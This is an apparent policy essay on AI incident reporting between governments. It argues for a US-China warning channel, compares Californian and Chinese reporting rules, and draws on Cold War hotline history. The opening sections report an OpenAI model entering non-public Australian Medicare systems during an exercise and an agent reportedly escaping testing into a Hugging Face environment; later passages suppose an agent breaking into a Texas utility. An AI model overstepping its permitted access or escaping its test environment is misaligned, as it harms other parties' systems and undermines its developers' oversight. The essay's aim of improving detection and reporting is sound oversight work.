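In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots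 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Australia and the United States are close allies that share intelligence daily, so distrust is unlikely to explain the delay. The information had to come from a private company, and a hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped while neither government knew about the incident. Some of the three months may have passed before anyone at the company understood what the model had done.

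The revised test would not have required a warning in this case, because only one of its questions gets a yes. The model reached computers in another country, but it did no major damage, and Australian officials would be unlikely to suspect an American attack. Yet the Australian government plainly thought it should have been told about the breach. A short list of events that governments always report, like the four diseases, may fix this. An obvious item would be unauthorised entry into another government's computers or into the systems that run its power or water.

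If the portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to an American company and found that it had said nothing for three months. They would have had little reason to believe the intrusion was an accident, even though nobody had stolen a patient's file. Chinese specialists already follow such cases. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, cites one in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The centre argues that the incident makes sustained communication between the two countries more important.

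### What companies must already report

A government can only report incidents it knows about, so reporting between governments depends on each country's rules for companies. The United States appears to have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The main American rule is a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and matters nationally because most of the leading developers are based in California. China's main rule is a set of national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025.

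| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most advanced models | Operators of networks and online services |
| What they report | Death or injury from a loss of control or stolen model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Cyber incidents above a threshold, such as a leak of more than a million people's data or losses above 5 million yuan |
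| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Usually the provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure |

In China, serious reports go quickly from the provinces to the national regulator. Reporting is much slower in the United States. In California, a developer can lawfully wait two weeks before telling a state office, which may then inform the federal government but does not have to. A New York law sets a 72-hour deadline, but it only takes effect in January 2027.

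The California law addresses AI more directly. It covers a model that deceives its own developer, even if no one has been harmed yet. The Chinese measures count leaked records and lost money, whether or not AI was involved. A separate Chinese rule requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to report illegal content, but that is mostly a different problem from an agent that escapes.

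Neither rule would clearly have covered an incident like the Australian one. Nobody was hurt, so most of the California definition does not apply. A Chinese developer in the same position could argue that the damage fell below the thresholds and that the affected network was abroad. Closing this gap seems more urgent than settling the wording of messages between the governments, and each country can do it alone. Each could require developers to tell a national authority within a day of their model entering a foreign system without permission, which would cover most of the cases the channel is meant for.

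Mandatory reporting could still discourage companies from looking for incidents. If a company is fined for each incident it reports, but nobody checks for incidents it misses, it has a reason to monitor less. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by promising limited immunity to pilots who report their own mistakes. An AI regulator could do the same for companies that report accidents promptly, and reserve its penalties for concealment.

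### Giving away secrets, and false alarms

Critics can object that every alert gives a rival intelligence. A Chinese warning about the agent in Texas would reveal to American officials which company had an agent that could break into a utility, and that the company's test environment had failed. It might also show them where to look for more weaknesses. Keeping the first message short limits this loss but does not remove it. But the electricity company's own logs would already contain much of the same information, so the warning reveals least when the agent has left the clearest traces.

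A government could also abuse the channel by describing a real attack as an accident. If its warning includes times and addresses, the recipient can check them. If the warning lists three computers and investigators find the intruder in thirty, they will know the sender was lying or badly informed. The naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because both sides had witnesses. Software also leaves records on both sides, although a skilled intruder can delete them.

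When few AI incidents are dangerous, even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose officials in one country examine 1,000 incidents a year, of which 10 could cause a crisis. If their test correctly flags 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, they will send about 59 warnings a year, and only 9 of them, or about 15 per cent, will concern a real danger.

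An office that expects routine messages can handle one warning a week, but a minister woken by each one would start ignoring them after a few months. The two governments could therefore use separate grades for routine notices and urgent warnings, and let the sender upgrade or withdraw a message as it learns more. They would also have to accept that a mistaken warning is not a hostile act. If officials are punished for false alarms, they will wait for proof and usually send the warning too late.

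### Hotlines that nobody answers

The United States and China already have several hotlines, but their record is discouraging. The two governments set up a line between their presidents in 1998. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in April 2001, American diplomats still spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who would not take their calls. The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, just after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

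The public record probably makes hotlines look worse than they are, because unanswered calls are more newsworthy than routine, successful ones. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021. He later told the Senate that he had wanted to reassure the Chinese because intelligence suggested they feared an American attack. Those calls got through, but Milley's staff had arranged them in advance.

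The equipment worked in 2023, but Chinese officials chose not to talk, so regular tests would not have helped. They most likely made that choice because a defence minister could not discuss a crisis before the party leadership had decided what to say.

An AI warning is easier for the recipient to handle than either of those calls. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted a conversation, and the Chinese side could frustrate them by not picking up. A government whose own model has escaped mainly wants to deliver a message, which can do some good even if the other side just reads it, checks its logs and says nothing. Silence becomes a problem again when the victim writes first to ask, "Is this yours?" If governments had to acknowledge such a question within a few hours, even without answering it, the victim would at least know that someone had received it.

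Governments could keep a line for reporting AI incidents ready by using it routinely, as Washington and Moscow did with their Cold War hotline. After it opened in 1963, operators sent test messages every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They often used passages from literature, which gave translators practice without causing political offence. From 1988 the two countries also ran permanent centres that exchanged routine notices about missile launches and inspections. Officers who handled these messages every week did not have to look up the procedure in an emergency.

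One risk of routine use is that a government may start using the line to complain. In October 2016 the Obama administration used one of these centres to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. That was a reasonable use of a reliable channel. But if a Chinese duty officer received mostly accusations about hacking, he or she would soon learn to pass every message to a superior and wait.

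The two offices could build up harmless traffic on the AI channel by exchanging a test message every day and rehearsing an invented incident every few months. They could also announce risky tests in advance, as the nuclear powers announce missile launches. A laboratory about to test a hacking agent would give the internet addresses it planned to use, so that foreign engineers who saw activity from them would know whom to call. But the notice would also reveal that the laboratory had a hacking agent worth testing, so rehearsals are a more realistic place to begin.
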